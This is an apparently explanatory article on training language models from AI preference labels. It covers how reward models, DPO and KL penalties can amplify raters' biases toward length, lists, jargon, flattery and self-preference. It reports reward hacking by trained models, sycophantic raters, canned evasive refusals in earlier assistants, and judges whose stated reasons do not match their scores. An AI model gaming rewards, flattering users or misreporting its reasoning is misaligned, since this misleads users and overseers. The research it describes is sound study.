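# Stylistic drift and proxy exploitation in preference training from AI feedback

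## How does preference training from AI feedback work?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. It learns to continue almost any passage, but it continues a bad one as readily as a good one. To turn it into an assistant, they usually train it next on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences, which are records of which of two answers to the same prompt was judged better. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people make these judgements, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another AI model does. Developers of image generators also train on preferences. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that Midjourney shows its users several images and trains on the ones they select.

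Comparisons are popular because judging is easier than writing. A person or a model can often pick the better of two poems without being able to write either. But a comparison records only that one answer beat another, not why, and both may be wrong. The winner may have been more accurate, or it may have been longer, warmer or more neatly laid out. Any effect this training has on style must come from this ambiguity about why answers win.

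### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose the prompt is "How do I keep a pot of basil alive on a windowsill?" The developer samples two answers from the model being trained, called the policy. Answer A gives the advice in bullet points under a heading and ends with a cheerful line. Answer B gives the same advice in two plain sentences.

A second model, the AI rater or judge, now receives the prompt and both answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) presents this as a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, a principle for choosing, the two answers labeled A and B, and an unfinished sentence for the rater to complete with a letter. The rater doesn't need to write anything, because the developer reads the probability it assigns to each letter and scales the two to add up to one. If A gets 0.73 and B gets 0.27, those numbers are the preference label,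 called a soft label because a hard label would record only that A won. More recent judges usually write out their reasoning before choosing, according to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of the course that accompanies his book.

The rater's choice can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed their raters each pair in both orders. The largest rater chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. To correct for this, they averaged the results from the two orders. This works for position because the order can be reversed without changing the answers, but it doesn't remove a preference for bullet points or cheerfulness, which are part of the answers themselves.

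The policy will go on to write answers that no rater has compared, and so the developer trains a reward model, a model that gives any single answer a score. The link between scores and comparisons is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model gives A 1.5 and B 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 10 and 9 also give 0.73.

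Training adjusts the reward model so that the probabilities from the formula fit the labels. For a pair with a hard label, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the winner. In the basil example the penalty is 0.31, and it would be 1.31 if the scores were swapped. A hard label's penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, so training on this pair always pushes the scores further apart, whereas the soft label of 0.73 is best fit by a gap of 1. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. When they let the rater reason before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and they had to limit these to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the trained assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

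In the last stage, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its starting probability. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write answer A, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty for A is 0.3, which lowers its score from 1.5 to 1.2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy among texts on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

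### Three ways to use the labels

Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, as just described, is the oldest of the three routes in use. Several algorithms can handle the reinforcement learning step. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the developer samples several answers to one prompt and scores each relative to the group. If four answers get 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.2, the average is 0.6, and the update makes only the last one more probable. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-n sampling, which means sampling n answers each time and keeping the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the starting model, by log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL scale, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. All these variants share a weakness because the reward model learned from answers written by an early version of the policy.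 Lee and colleagues call the reward model "stale" once the policy produces answers unlike the ones it learned from.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that any policy trained under a KL penalty implies a reward for each answer. This reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The shared term cancels when two answers are compared, so the developer can put the implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of B. With β at 0.1, the implied reward gap is 0.14, and the formula gives a probability of 0.53 that A is preferred. If A is the labelled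 winner, training continues to raise A relative to B, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Training needs only a fixed set of labelled pairs, with no sampling from the policy. UltraFeedback, an early public dataset with AI labels, did much to make DPO popular.

The judge's score can also serve directly as the reward, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues asked the judge to rate a single answer from 1 to 10, weighted each possible score by the probability the judge gave it, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. If the judge gives 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the result is 7.4, or about 0.42 after rescaling. On a summarisation task, human annotators preferred the policy trained this way to one trained through a reward model in 60% of comparisons, with a judge of the same size in both cases. A more recent form gives the judge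 a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for each prompt. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, reproduces one for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Its criteria include exactly five artefacts, which anyone can count, but also "informative and engaging language" and a sense of intrigue. Criteria like these last two make stylistic preferences an explicit part of the reward and leave the judge to decide what counts as engaging.

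### The score and what it stands for

In all three cases, training raises a proxy reward, a number that stands in for quality. The gold standard is an independent measure of the quality the developer wants. It is expensive in practice because it normally requires asking many people. Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, predicts that the proxy reward and the gold standard will diverge.

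In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Training beyond the gold score's peak is overoptimisation. More labels and larger proxy models gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) states the result in terms of K, the divergence the policy is allowed. Gold reward grows roughly with the square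 root of K up to some point, then declines.

Overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and related methods. Correcting for length in the training objective did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

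These experiments are limited as evidence about style because the gold standard in both was a model, a reward model in the first and GPT-4 in the second. If AI raters generally rate a certain style of writing highly, such a gold standard will too, and drift towards that style will count as improvement. The curves show that a proxy can diverge from its target, but not whether people would have disliked the result sooner.

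### Why developers use AI raters, and how many do

The term RLAIF comes from *Constitutional AI*, in which researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They wanted oversight that could grow with the models' abilities, an assistant that explained its refusals instead of dodging, and a training goal that anyone could read. They wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They collected 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and mixed them with 135,296 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google directly compared AI and human labels, and human evaluators liked the two resulting models about equally.

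Constitutional AI also produced what may be the first published case of stylistic drift and proxy exploitation in this kind of training. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most answers to hostile prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" though nothing in the prompts called for it. The researchers attributed this behavior to Goodhart's law.

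The most obvious reason AI feedback spread is that it is cheaper than human feedback. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and an AI label at less than a cent. At those rates, a set of comparisons as large as Anthropic's would cost under $2,000 from a model and at least $180,000 from people. AI feedback is also faster. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human labels delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and a change of goal can mean collecting new labels, whereas a developer with an AI rater can edit the instructions and run it again. AI feedback can also be used for tasks that have no answer to check. A program can verify a sum or test code, but it cannot verify the tone of a condolence letter. For tasks like this, where style makes up much of the quality, a judge model is the only cheap source of reward.

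It is hard to establish how common AI raters have become. Lambert calls RLAIF a default method in post-training. He cites NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models as trained on a mixture of human preferences and feedback from language models, and says that many new projects use no human data. But he also reports that the leading laboratories still guard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that nobody outside them knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. Because this is one practitioner's survey and not a count, it supports saying that AI raters are routine, especially in open and academic work, but not attributing a trait of any particular commercial chatbot to them.

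### Stylistic drift, and four claims about it

Stylistic drift is a change in the manner of a model's outputs that the task did not call for, either during training or between model generations. The basil answer may become longer, more decorated or more effusive while its advice stays the same. Preference training allows this because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, a reward model combines tone, format, length and taste with helpfulness and honesty in a single number. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Random errors tend to cancel over many thousands of labels, but a consistent bias remains, and the reward model can learn it. The rule is folk wisdom, however, and the several claims in it need separate proof.

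The easiest claim to test is that AI raters have stylistic leanings. The test uses minimal pairs, which are answers that differ in only one feature, such as the basil advice with and without bullet points. The rater compares the two versions in both orders, and the test is repeated over many prompts. If the rater picks the bulleted version well over half the time, it has a leaning toward bullet points. Whether that leaning is a fault depends on what readers prefer, so people have to judge the same pairs.

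Testing the rater alone cannot show that training amplifies a feature, because amplification is a change in the policy. Showing it requires measuring how often the feature appears in the same model's outputs before and after training, preferably at several points along the way, and comparing that rate with the feature's rate among the winning answers in the labelled data. Training has amplified the feature if it is more common in the outputs than in the winning answers, and has only copied it if the rates match. A control run on labels balanced so that the feature no longer predicts the winner would show whether the labels were the cause. Lee and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning might amplify the biases of AI raters in this way, but they did not test it.

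Only people can determine whether they like the result less, by blindly comparing outputs with equally good content. These comparisons need to account for length in particular. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy to its starting point 71% of the time, but only 59% after a statistical correction for its longer summaries. A single comparison may also miss what users actually complain about. A closing line that pleases once can grate when it ends every answer, and readers would have to see many outputs from the same model to notice this.

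The hardest claim to prove is that using an AI rater causes the drift. Testing it requires two training runs that differ only in who labelled the pairs, with the same prompts, answers and distance from the starting model. If both runs drift in the same way, the cause is optimising a proxy, and switching to human labels would not fix it. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that Anthropic's earlier assistants, trained on human labels for harmlessness, fell back on canned refusals because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.

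## Which styles do AI raters favour, and do people agree?

AI raters tend to favour answers that are longer, more heavily formatted, broader and more agreeable. People share some of these preferences. For instance, they like lists about as much as reward models do, but they usually reject padding and needless jargon. The evidence comes from tests of the raters before anyone trained a policy on their labels.

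### Measuring a leaning

Minimal pairs give the cleanest test, but they are hard to make. When a researcher asks a language model to add bullet points to an answer, the model may also tidy the wording, and the rater may be responding to the tidying. One way around this is to have a model add the bullet points and then remove them from its own rewrite. The rater then compares the two rewrites, which have both had the same sort of tidying.

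Where nobody can build such pairs, researchers use regression on features. They collect ordinary pairs of answers along with the rater's choices, count the features in each answer, and fit a formula like Bradley and Terry's in which every feature has its own weight:

log-odds that A wins = w₁ × (extra words in A) + w₂ × (extra lists in A) + …

If the weight for one extra list is 0.7, adding a list to answer A roughly doubles the odds that the rater prefers it, which raises A's chance from 50% to 67% when the two answers are otherwise equal. But answers with lists are often longer and may also be more thorough, and a regression can only separate the effects of the features included in it.

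With either method, two measures are used to compare the rater with people who judge the same pairs. Skew, calculated separately for the rater and for people, is the share of pairs in which they pick the version with the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the rater and the human majority choose differently. A rater can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose the rater and people each pick the bulleted version in six of ten pairs. Their skews are identical, but they could disagree on as many as eight pairs, because they may not have picked it in the same six.

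### Five features, tested separately

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to test length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user), with 100 questions for each. For length, formatting and jargon, they took short questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. For sycophancy, they generated questions that voice an opinion, for example about whether modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote all the answers.

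Seven AI raters judged the pairs. Four were open reward models trained on Skywork, a large collection of preference data. The other three were general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that the researchers asked which answer was better. Three people also judged each pair. Most were paid participants recruited through the site Prolific, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these needed expert knowledge.

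| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Pairs on which all three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | about as often | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 57% |
| Agreement with the user | a little less often than people | about 50% | 22% |

The reward models preferred lists 89.5% of the time. This is the most striking result in the table but the least worrying, because people chose the structured version about as often and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. A list may simply be easier to read when the question is short and factual.

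The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version slightly less than half the time, so a test of the raters alone would have found no preference for jargon. People chose that version about a fifth of the time, and the reward models disagreed with them on more than half of the jargon pairs. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices on jargon were essentially useless for predicting what people would choose.

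People chose the more sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models were close to that. The general-purpose models chose it 75% to 85% of the time, even though the flattery was mild because the instructions for rewriting were not to be "over the top". The general-purpose models also differed widely from people on length and vagueness.

The vagueness result should be treated with more caution than the others. Miscalibration was above 50%, but the human preferences came from the researchers, who know the field and had a hypothesis about what the raters would do. A newcomer might have preferred the broad overview. The paired answers may also have differed in more than vagueness. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues print at length, the vague answer has eight labelled headings and the specific one has none, so a rater that favours structure would have chosen the vague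 answer anyway.

Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. That number overstates how wrong they were, because the majorities were themselves unreliable. The last column of the table is calculated from the published agreement rates, which count a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. The three-person panels judging length and sycophancy were unanimous less than a quarter of the time, which is the rate expected if each person had chosen between the two responses at random. The comparison is rough, since participants could also answer "tie", but even a rater that knew average human taste perfectly would often have disagreed with majorities like these.

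The difference in skew is better evidence. Random disagreement among people pulls their skew towards 50%, so the 33.7% for padded answers probably understates how much people dislike padding. Each human rate comes from about 100 pairs and could be off by eight or nine points, but the gaps on length and jargon are both about 26 points, too large to come from sampling error alone.

Some of these leanings probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these labels as human preferences. If that is right, the reward models' preference for lists came from people, and so did at least some of their tolerance for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, however, the features had an average correlation of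 +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Retraining the reward models on pairs in which the answer with the feature loses narrowed the gaps, mostly for jargon and vagueness.

### Style against accuracy

A preference for style does more damage if it leads a rater to overlook mistakes. In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares each model's answers to 500 questions with those of an early version of GPT-4. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness.

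The overall scores were nearly identical to the scores for style and completeness. The top-scoring model was a version of Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO. On a scale where the GPT-4 baseline gets 50, it scored 68 overall, 74 for completeness and 73 for style, but 54 for correctness and 17 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues describe its answers as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, and call the pattern "stylistic reward hacking".

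These scores alone don't show that style decided the verdicts. The same judge produced all six ratings, and its ratings for style may have followed its overall choice instead of driving it. So Feuer and colleagues also altered the winner's answers and measured how much the score fell:

| Change to the answers | Loss in score |
|---|---|
| Made bland and repetitive | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
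| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalised brevity almost five times as heavily as a serious error, which is hard to defend, particularly as the model that shortened the answers was told to keep every factual claim. The penalty for sarcasm is less informative, because sarcasm affected the whole answer while the error affected one fact in a long one, and many people would also reject an assistant that was trying to annoy them. Nobody asked people to judge the altered answers, so the experiment shows what this judge penalised but not how far its judgments differed from those of readers.

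*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) compares AI and expert marking of language models' answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave GPT-4.1's written paper 88 points out of 100. The human examining committee agreed that the writing was excellent, and GPT-4.1's text was almost indistinguishable from a lawyer's draft. But every model got zero for its use of legal provisions, because the models had cited statutes that don't exist and applied real ones to irrelevant points. This is only one exam and one judge, but the failure is what one would expect from a rater that takes polish as a sign of correctness. The judge may also have favoured GPT-4.1 because both models came from the same developer.

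### Do raters favour their own writing?

Several research groups have found that language models rate their own writing and judgements above those of other models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reviews this work. Some of this preference may be deserved, because a strong model often writes the better answer. But part of it remained after researchers controlled for quality, and it extended to other models from the same family.

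One proposed explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and these probabilities can be used to calculate a passage's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. If the words of a passage have a typical probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. A model's own output generally has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by picking words to which it gave a high probability. If a rater gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, it will favour its own writing, even without recognising it. It will also favour other writing that is conventional in the same way, and will tend to prefer stock phrases to unexpected ones.

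Lehr and colleagues criticise earlier studies for mostly observing the bias without manipulating its supposed cause. One study found only a correlation between a model's preference for its own text and its ability to recognise that text. A simpler explanation is that a model may treat a certain style as good, and therefore both write in it and reward it. It would then favour text in that style regardless of who wrote it.

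In preference training, the two explanations often predict the same label, but they suggest different remedies. If raters favour text because it is familiar, a developer could reduce the bias by using a rater from another model family, for which the policy's writing would be less predictable. If models from different families have learned to favour the same styles, changing raters would do little to reduce it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving raters passages that are equally predictable but differ in style, and then passages in one style that differ in predictability.

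Lehr and colleagues' own experiments tested how models respond to their names, not their prose. They asked models to match each word in lists of pleasant and unpleasant words with one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini. Through its public website, GPT-4o gave the self-favouring answer 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API, where the model wasn't told what it was, the rates fell to 51% and 53%. Adding one line that identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT brought both rates back above 90%. When the line instead identified it as the competitor, it favoured its own real name in fewer than 1% of answers.

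This is strong causal evidence, but it has limited bearing on style, because in ordinary preference labelling the rater sees two unsigned answers and so cannot favour an answer for carrying its name. When a text is attributed, the label may even count against AI. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that people and AI models judging literary style are biased towards text attributed to human authors. A rater could therefore favour AI prose when it is unsigned and mark down the same prose when it is labelled as AI-written.

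### Nonsense that scores well

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how GPT models rate nonsensical literary prose. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report, describes the experiment. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man who walks along a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He then produced increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10, and repeated the tests many times. The most extreme versions included sentences such as "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", followed by a description of photons whispering prayers.

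The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense above the plain text, including when their reasoning features were on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to questions about literature.

The size of the effect is unclear. AFP gives no scores and no response from OpenAI, and the research had not been peer reviewed. Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. If so, a low score for one of those phrases would no longer show that the underlying leaning had gone.

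Heilig's result fits poorly with the idea that raters simply reward predictable text, because an image like a corpus haemorrhaging through a hash is very unpredictable word by word. Familiarity could still play a part if the models have learned to associate such imagery with mentions of literary quality, but the preference would then be for a genre's mannerisms rather than for probable words.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge who was not involved, told AFP that the models' judgement had been "short circuited" but that he wasn't sure people were so different. AFP mentions no human ratings of the same sentences, which would be needed to answer him. A person asked to score literary quality might also give three flat sentences about a man in the rain a 2 and something strange a higher mark for effort. We would learn little from those scores about which text the person would rather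 read.

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), an older experiment, gave language models statements that people had already rated for profundity. The statements were mundane, motivational or pseudo-profound. The pseudo-profound ones sounded deep but had no clear meaning. Both people and models rated these above the mundane statements, but the models scored them higher than people did. When the prompt included worked examples, the models' ratings of pseudo-profound statements fell until they no longer differed significantly from people's. Two of the ten prompts removed GPT-4's bias towards profundity, but the other models still rated the pseudo-profound statements too high. People can evidently make the same kind of error, and a developer can correct some of it in a capable rater by changing the instructions.

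*What is Good?* (2026) took literary passages, weakened one feature at a time, such as vocabulary, rhythm, voice or sentence structure, and had two reasoning models rate the results. The scores depended much more on structure and voice than on vocabulary alone. Heilig's results are compatible with this, because the substitutions that turn a man in the rain into whispering photons change a passage's voice as well as its words. The same work found that the reasons the models gave did not always match the way they scored. A judge that writes out its reasoning before choosing can therefore cite clarity or insight while its scores depend on something else, so developers need to test the choices as well as read the explanations.

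### How wide is the gap?

The most extreme disagreement comes from an informal test by a blogger who drafts essays with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The blogger sampled five versions of a paragraph, had a model pick the best, and thought the winner was worse than the paragraph it was meant to replace. The blogger then compared human-written text with model rewrites without knowing which was which. The blogger preferred the human text in 90% of cases, and the AI judge preferred it in 5%. A judge choosing at random would have preferred the human text about 50% of the time, so the AI judge consistently chose the text the blogger liked less.

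The test establishes little beyond this result, because it relies on one reader's taste, one grading prompt and one kind of essay. The blogger also suspected the judge before running it. Hiding the source protects against bias less than usual, because a reader who dislikes typical AI prose can recognise it and vote against it. In a later test on 40 paragraphs, the blogger admitted to recognising some of the human originals.

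Other readers have different tastes. dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT schreibt für viele die fesselnderen Kurzgeschichten* (2026) reports on research in which readers sometimes liked short stories by AI better than stories by human authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found that readers preferred such outputs even to the work of expert writers. Neither result shows that the AI judge was right, since readers may have liked these texts for reasons that no rater rewards. But the results do show that the blogger's 90% doesn't represent how people in general judge AI writing.

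AI raters and people agree fairly well when ranking whole models. Feuer and colleagues compared rankings of eight leading models and found a correlation of 0.81 between Arena-Hard-Auto, where an AI judge decides, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. Feuer and colleagues also compared both with HELM and LiveBench, two benchmarks that can check answers against known solutions. The human votes correlated with these at 0.68 and 0.65, and the AI judge's scores at 0.40 and 0.51. This fits the view that AI judges give accuracy less weight than people do, although differences this size could be chance in so small a sample. Lee and colleagues' results also suggest agreement, since their human evaluators liked policies trained on AI labels and on human labels about equally.

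These results are consistent with the large gaps on minimal pairs. A strong model's answers are usually better than a weak model's in many ways at once, so even a rater with unusual preferences can recognise them as better. Bharadwaj and colleagues deliberately removed those differences and kept only the feature they expected to mislead raters, so their 39.4% should not be read as the error rate on ordinary comparisons. Preference training lies somewhere between the two cases. Developers often sample both answers from the same model, and when the content is similar, a slight preference for one style can decide the label.

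## How can a small bias in the labels become a strong habit?

A rater that picks the more decorated of two equally good answers 55% of the time, or at odds of 1.22 to 1, looks almost neutral. Training can turn that leaning into a habit because, under a KL penalty with weight β, the policy raises the odds in the labels to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, 1.22 to 1 becomes more than 7 to 1.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

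Training with a KL penalty searches for the policy that maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, derive the solution with Lagrange multipliers:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r its reward and π_ref the starting model. The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Further changes don't help, because any reward gained by shifting probability from one answer to another is outweighed by the added penalty. DPO uses the same formula, solved for the reward instead of the policy.

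Suppose that 5% of the starting model's answers end with a cheerful line, and that the rater picks the answer with the line in 55% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. The Bradley–Terry formula turns 55% into a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of a cheerful line by exp(0.20/β):

| β | Multiplier on the odds | Share of answers with the line | KL divergence from this change |
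|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 13% | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 28% | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 74% | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 23,000 | 99.9% | 3.0 |

Training amplifies the bias in the labels. If the developer draws the pairs at random from the starting model, the line appears in about 5.5% of the winning answers, but at β = 0.1 the trained policy uses it five times as often. The penalty does little to prevent this because the increase from 5% to 28% adds a KL divergence of only 0.29 (last column), less than picking the best of three samples would add.

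A reward model can easily learn such a bias. Among 100,000 random pairs, about 9,500 have the line in only one answer, and that answer wins about 5,225 times, which is nearly ten standard deviations above an even split.

Several small biases can add up to an exaggerated style even if none of them dominates. Suppose there are ten stylistic features, each present in 5% of answers, and answers with a given feature win 55% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the average number of features per answer rises from 0.5 to nearly 3, and the share of answers with at least one rises from 40% to 96%.

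### What the example assumes

The example assumes that training reaches the optimum, which is often far from the starting model. If scores also vary for other reasons, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum at β = 0.1 lies at a KL divergence of about 50. Picking the best of 60,000 samples reaches a divergence of only 10. A run that stops before the optimum will produce a smaller share of cheerful lines than the table gives. The example also keeps β fixed, whereas Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target.

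The other assumption is that the feature is independent of everything else the reward model scores. If cheerful lines tend to appear in thorough answers, and the reward model scores thoroughness highly, the share of answers with cheerful lines will rise further. If cheerful lines mostly appear in careless answers, that share may fall despite the rater's bias toward them. This is one reason testing a rater on minimal pairs cannot predict how often a feature will appear after training.

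Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A developer who scales up the rewards can therefore strengthen a bias without changing β. GRPO can enlarge small reward gaps in a similar way.

Best-of-n sampling has no β. If the cheerful line is the only thing that separates the scores, the best of 16 answers has the line whenever at least one of the 16 does, which happens 56% of the time. The size of the bias makes no difference in this case, because the highest-scoring answer is chosen however small its lead. If the scores also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1, the best answer has the line only about 7% of the time with 16 samples and 9% with 1,000. So a small bias matters most when the answers would otherwise have similar scores.

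The formula for the divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper limit. Gao and colleagues treat it as exact, which is correct if no two samples have the same score, but ties make the true value lower. When only the line matters, almost all scores tie, and with 16 samples the divergence is about 1.0, while the formula gives 1.8.

Reinforcement learning stopped at a divergence of 1.8 would produce the line about as often as best-of-16 does, around 7% of the time when scores vary by the same amount. It can produce much stronger habits because it usually reaches a higher divergence. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while the divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

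### Where quality peaks

The optimal-policy formula describes how far a feature can spread, but not whether the spread leaves anyone worse off. Gao and colleagues measured the latter in their synthetic experiment, using a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. They fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. In both curves, d is the square root of the KL divergence, the starting policy scores zero, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight.

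| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. The gain disappears at d = 4, a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the divergence.

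Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and its prediction held at 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at the start, so it cannot be right there. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

The fitted β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, so policies could be optimised further against larger proxies before the gold score declined. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. That comparison covers only two sizes, and all the policies were versions of GPT-3.

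The later studies of DPO and reward optimisation described earlier support the general pattern of a rise followed by a fall. For best-of-n, Gao's curve also grows at first with the square root of the divergence, because the gold score is close to αd when d is small. The exact formulas have less support than the general pattern, and none of these experiments measured a stylistic habit.

Because the gold standard was itself a model, the curves measure only the proxy reward model's errors in predicting its labeller's judgments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller can also be wrong about what people want. The cheerful-line example shows this second kind of error, since the reward model has learned the rater's 55% preference perfectly and the line still becomes more common.

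Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the final gold score. They assume that the constants stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up across stages. New labels from the same rater could correct the reward model's mistakes about long or unusual answers, but they would also repeat the rater's bias in every stage.

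### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four main ways in which optimising a measure can become useless or harmful. Each has a plausible counterpart in style.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a proxy tracks quality imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose a rater's score for a condolence letter is the sum of its quality and random error, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A letter that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. The top-scoring letter in a batch will usually be worse than its score, but it is still the best guess at which letter is best. Gao and colleagues point out that this variant alone cannot make the gold score fall, because expected quality rises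 with the proxy score. *Embedded Agency* suggests that it is also the easiest variant to handle, since one can discount high scores in advance.

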